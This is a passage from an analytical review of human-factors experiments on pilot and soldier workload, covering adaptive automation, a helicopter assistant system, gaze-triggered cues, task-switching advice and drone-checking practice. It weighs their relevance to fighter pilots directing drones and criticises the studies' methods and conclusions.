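Adaptive automation takes over a task when the pilot has too much to do and gives it back when the pilot has capacity to spare. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Software estimates the pilot's workload from signs such as heart rate, pupil size and gaze, which sensors collect along with data about the flight. The automation takes a task when the estimate rises above an upper limit and returns it when the estimate falls below a lower one. The lower limit keeps the pilot from having too little to do.

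Workload is hard to estimate from the body's signals, which are noisy and vary from person to person. Vogl and colleagues at the Army's aeromedical laboratory consider it infeasible for now to turn raw signals into handovers in real time. Instead, they used IMPRINT, the program behind Andrews's model, to calculate in advance the load of all 192 possible combinations of their laboratory tasks. The software could then look up the load of the past ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. When the load crossed the upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal would help most. Their experiment therefore tested what happens at a handover, but not whether sensors could trigger one at the right moment.

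Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, each did four ten-minute sessions at a desktop computer. They handled four kinds of task at once, including managing fuel and responding to warning lights. These were the same kinds of task as in the Army's earlier experiment, and the automation was slightly better at them than a novice.

The sessions differed in what the display showed and how handovers happened. With an open display, the aviator saw a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a handover. With an opaque display, the aviator saw only switches showing which tasks the software had. In voluntary sessions, a switch changed color to suggest a handover and the aviator decided whether to accept. In forced sessions, the software took tasks and gave them back without the aviator's approval.

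Vogl and colleagues combined several measures of each outcome and tested whether the display or the handover affected it. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect.

| Outcome | Open or opaque display | Voluntary or forced handover |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Effect (p = 0.002) | No clear effect (p = 0.205) |
| Situation awareness | Effect (p = 0.005) | Effect (p < 0.001) |
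| Trust | No clear effect (p = 0.098) | Effect (p = 0.002) |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that open displays raised workload and that voluntary handovers improved trust and awareness. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default.

The report's conclusion about displays is hard to accept because its own averages contradict it. Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly between displays, and both were performance scores. On the multitasking score, where higher is better under the report's scoring rule, aviators averaged about 0.80 with the open display and 0.63 with the opaque one. With the open display, they also responded slightly better to the warning lights and were much better at predicting what would happen next. The report's text describes all three results in reverse, so either the averages are mislabeled or the conclusion is backward. The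 aviators' NASA-TLX ratings don't settle the question, since they were between 60 and 62 in all four kinds of session. This result is not a sound basis for designing cockpits that hide information from pilots.

The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. When aviators controlled the handovers, they averaged 0.84 out of 1 on questions about what was going on, compared with 0.64 when the software did. Some of that gap may arise because one question asked which tasks had been automated, which aviators would remember more easily if they had made the switch themselves. In forced sessions, aviators also spent 26 percent of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 13 percent in voluntary sessions. Unless the software kept that task for longer in forced sessions, aviators were watching a job they had not chosen to give up, so automating it gave them less relief.

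Voluntary handovers add a decision, and the prompt arrives when the pilot is busiest. In this experiment, the extra decisions had no clear effect on overall workload. But every session included adaptive automation, so the results can't show whether aviators would have been busier without it. Some earlier laboratory work with people supervising several uncrewed vehicles found that adaptive automation lowered workload compared with manual control, and helped more than automation that was always on.

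Switching a task between manual and automatic control also adds workload. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, reports three experiments with 120 participants on a similar set of desktop tasks, in which workload stayed higher for a while after a switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation takes 10 points off the pilot's load while it runs, and that each switch adds 5 points for 15 seconds. Handing a task over and taking it back then adds 2 × 5 × 15 = 150 point-seconds, so the automation has to run for more than 15 seconds before it reduces the pilot's total load. In a fight where the load rises and falls every few seconds, automation that followed it closely could make the pilot busier.

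### An artificial crew member for helicopters

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich have tried adaptive help on a job much closer to directing CCAs. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes a two-person military helicopter crew whose commander also directs several reconnaissance drones. Directing the drones adds to the commander's work and leaves less attention for the helicopter, so the pilot at the controls has to do more of the work of running it. An F-22 has no second crew member to take on that work.

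The Munich system predicts overload from the mission plan. Software breaks the plan into small tasks, down to individual checklist items, and lays them out on a timeline. Each task has ratings for eight kinds of mental demand, and the total includes a penalty when two tasks need the same mental resource. If the total for a future moment passes a limit, the software predicts a peak in workload. It can also identify the tasks causing the peak, which a heart-rate monitor could not do. The software also uses the crew's gaze, button presses and speech to infer what they are doing now, so it can detect that they have forgotten something.

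The system's designers wanted it to interfere as little as possible. If the crew has overlooked a task but has the capacity to do it, a message alerts them. If the extra task would overload them, the software simplifies it, for instance by offering a solution they can accept with one button. The software takes over a task completely only when the crew can't cope and the risk is high, and then a synthetic voice announces what it has done.

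In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was busy taking off and finding the helicopter's position on the map, and had not started the after-takeoff checklist, which includes switching on the electronic warfare equipment. The software completed the checklist, and the pilot rated this help 6 out of 7 for supportiveness.

The military helicopter pilots in the experiment assessed 45 interventions in this way. They felt supported in 84 percent of them, and thought the software had done too much in 11 percent and too little in 14 percent. Brand and Schulte also credit the system with saving the simulated helicopter several times, once by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. This is good evidence that the system catches mistakes, but not that it lowers workload, because the crews flew no missions without it for comparison. Brand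 and Schulte decided against a controlled comparison because expert pilots are scarce and such complex missions are hard to repeat exactly.

In 22 percent of the interventions, or about ten of the 45, the pilot did not clearly understand what kind of help the system was giving. A pilot must check when unsure whether the software has finished a checklist or only suggested it. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing in advance who will do what, which would help but would also give the crew one more message to take in.

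The system's dependence on a plan is a bigger obstacle for fighters. A transport helicopter's tasks follow a fairly predictable order, while an enemy pilot can ruin a fighter's plan in seconds. The Munich software can react to unexpected events but can't foresee them. It would probably help an F-22 pilot more with routes, fuel and checklists than with sudden peaks in workload during a fight. Engineers also have to describe every task and its demands to the software beforehand. For a fighter with several types of CCA, that would be a lot of work, and they would have to redo part of it whenever the drones' software changed.

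### Cues for events the pilot has missed

A much simpler aid leaves every task with the human and only points out what they have not looked at. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested this on 25 people with military ties, most of them officer cadets. Each supervised three simulated drone operators protecting a convoy. When something important changed, such as the loss of a drone, an eye tracker checked whether the participant had looked at the right part of the display. If they had not done so within three seconds, a message or a flashing box appeared.

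Participants did one run with the cues and one without, and scored higher with the cues. But the improvement was clear only among those who had the cues on their second run, so Jei and colleagues suspect that practice explains some of it.

Practice can't easily explain all of it, though. If practice alone had mattered, the people who had the cues on their first run should have done better on their second, without them, but they did about equally well on both. The simplest explanation is that practice and the cues, which were a few flashing boxes, each helped by a similar amount. That would make the cues worth roughly one extra run of experience, which is a useful gain.

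The experiment had no workload questionnaire, and participants' pupils were about the same size with and without the cues. The cues seem to have required very little effort, since 88 percent of participants said they had not noticed them. The cues did not help participants decide faster after an interruption. Eye tracking can show that a pilot looked at a symbol, but not that the pilot understood it.

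A fighter pilot often looks outside and can miss a flashing box on a display. Jei and colleagues were planning to add sound for people looking away from the screen, but a pilot is already listening to the radio. The system that Smith and Schnell tried in real flight both lowered workload and improved performance, which suggests that designers can overcome such problems, at least for a pilot monitoring one autopilot.

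### Advice on when to switch tasks

Decision support goes further than a cue by suggesting what to do. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, studied 28 U.S. Army soldiers in simulated ground combat. Two teams of 14 each fought ten missions over five days. Each squad of seven, made up of a commander, three drivers and three gunners, ran one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. In half of the missions, software alerted the soldiers when switching tasks or calling a prepared maneuver might help, and a tool let them pass tasks to one another.

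Mullins and Fiore judged the system by "cognitive efficiency", which compares how well a team did with how hard its members felt they were working. Fiore had helped to develop the team version of this measure, which *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Develop a Measure of Team Cognitive Efficiency* introduced in 2013. The calculation is:

efficiency = standardized performance − standardized workload

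Standardizing the performance and workload scores expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, so that the two can be combined in one sum. Performance was how quickly the team finished the mission. Workload was measured with the NASA-TLX, leaving out its question about the person's own performance.

The team whose members knew each other less well rose from −0.70 without the system to 0.00 with it, while the other team rose from −0.27 to −0.07. Software that suggests who should do what may partly make up for teammates not knowing each other's habits, but two teams are too few to be sure.

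The measure suits the argument about CCAs in one way, because it allows that a busier pilot may be worth having if the results improve enough. But it doesn't show whether the pilot's workload fell. A team scores 0.6 if it finishes 0.6 standard deviations faster with the same workload, if it takes just as long but reports 0.6 less workload, or if it finishes 1.0 faster but reports 0.4 more workload. Mullins and Fiore report only the combined score, so a reader can't tell which of these happened. They write as though workload had gone up and performance had gone up more.

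Drivers and gunners gained about equally from the system, while commanders gained much less. Everyone on a team shared the same mission time, so the difference must come from workload. The system must have saved commanders less work than it saved the others, or added more. Mullins and Fiore think this is because commanders had to evaluate the software's suggestions before passing them on.

Of the three roles, the commander's is closest to a battle manager's, so this result is discouraging for CCAs. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only four commanders and the difference between roles disappeared in the most detailed version of the analysis. The soldiers could also hand tasks to each other. A pilot alone in a cockpit who is advised to switch tasks has to stop the first task or give it to software.

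### Forty-five minutes of practice

Pilots who must check what drones tell them can learn to do it faster. In the French experiment described earlier, 45 minutes of practice made military aircrew quicker and more accurate at judging a drone's statements. Hurault and colleagues had 18 of the 40 aircrew work through 160 examples on an ordinary computer, without flying, and told them after each one whether they had been right. The other 22 had no practice.

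Hurault and colleagues had expected practice to lower reported workload as well. It fell from 14.0 to 12.5 in the group that practiced and from 14.4 to 13.2 in the group that didn't, and the two drops did not differ meaningfully. Both groups were probably just getting used to the simulator.

The workload questionnaire had little chance of detecting the time that practice saved. Each 15-minute flight contained ten judgments, and participants spent the rest of it following the terrain at low altitude. Practice saved about 1.1 seconds per judgment, or 11 seconds in 900, but participants rated the workload of the whole flight. Practice may well have made the judgments themselves easier. A second task, or an eye or brain measure taken during the judgments, would have tested this better.

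The gain was also narrow. The group practiced the same kind of puzzle they later faced in the air, and Hurault and colleagues tested them only once, a day afterward. The result doesn't show whether the skill would last for months or help with other kinds of check, such as whether a drone's route makes sense. If each kind needs its own practice, squadrons will have to fit the additional hours into a training schedule that already covers everything else a fighter pilot does.

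### Less work, or better work for the same effort

| Measure | Who tried it | Reported workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive automation (Vogl and colleagues) | Army aviators on desktop tasks | About the same in every version, with no manual baseline | Better understanding with voluntary handovers |
| Artificial crew member (Brand and Schulte) | Military helicopter pilots in a mission simulator | No comparison | Caught errors, with no comparison |
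| Cues for missed events (Jei and colleagues) | Mostly officer cadets in a command-center simulator | Not asked | Better |
| Advice on switching tasks (Mullins and Fiore) | Soldiers in simulated ground vehicles | Published only in a combined score | Published only in a combined score |
| Practice at checking (Hurault and colleagues) | Military aircrew in a virtual fighter | Fell equally with and without practice | Fewer errors and faster answers |

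None of the five experiments shows that its measure made people less busy. The evidence for better performance without extra effort is strongest for the cues and the practice, and that improvement may be nearly as valuable to an air force. A pilot who makes fewer mistakes when checking targets can more safely command armed drones, even if the job feels just as hard. The French aircrew came closest to a fighter pilot's situation because they had to fly a fast jet while judging information from a drone, but they didn't command drones or fight an enemy.

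None of the five experiments had fighter pilots direct several drones. In Andrews's model of that task, delegating more to the drones barely lowered workload.

Practice is also the clearest example of moving work out of the cockpit, because the pilot does it before the flight. During mission planning, pilots could also make some of the decisions that adaptive automation creates. The experiment with the Army aviators suggests that pilots should consent to a handover, but asking for consent during a fight interrupts a pilot who is already overloaded. The pilot could agree before takeoff that the software may take over tasks such as fuel management and drone formation-keeping whenever missiles are in the air, much as an F-35 pilot can set in advance the rule for declaring a target hostile. The pilot would still make the decision, but at a quieter time, and would have to remember it during the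 fight.
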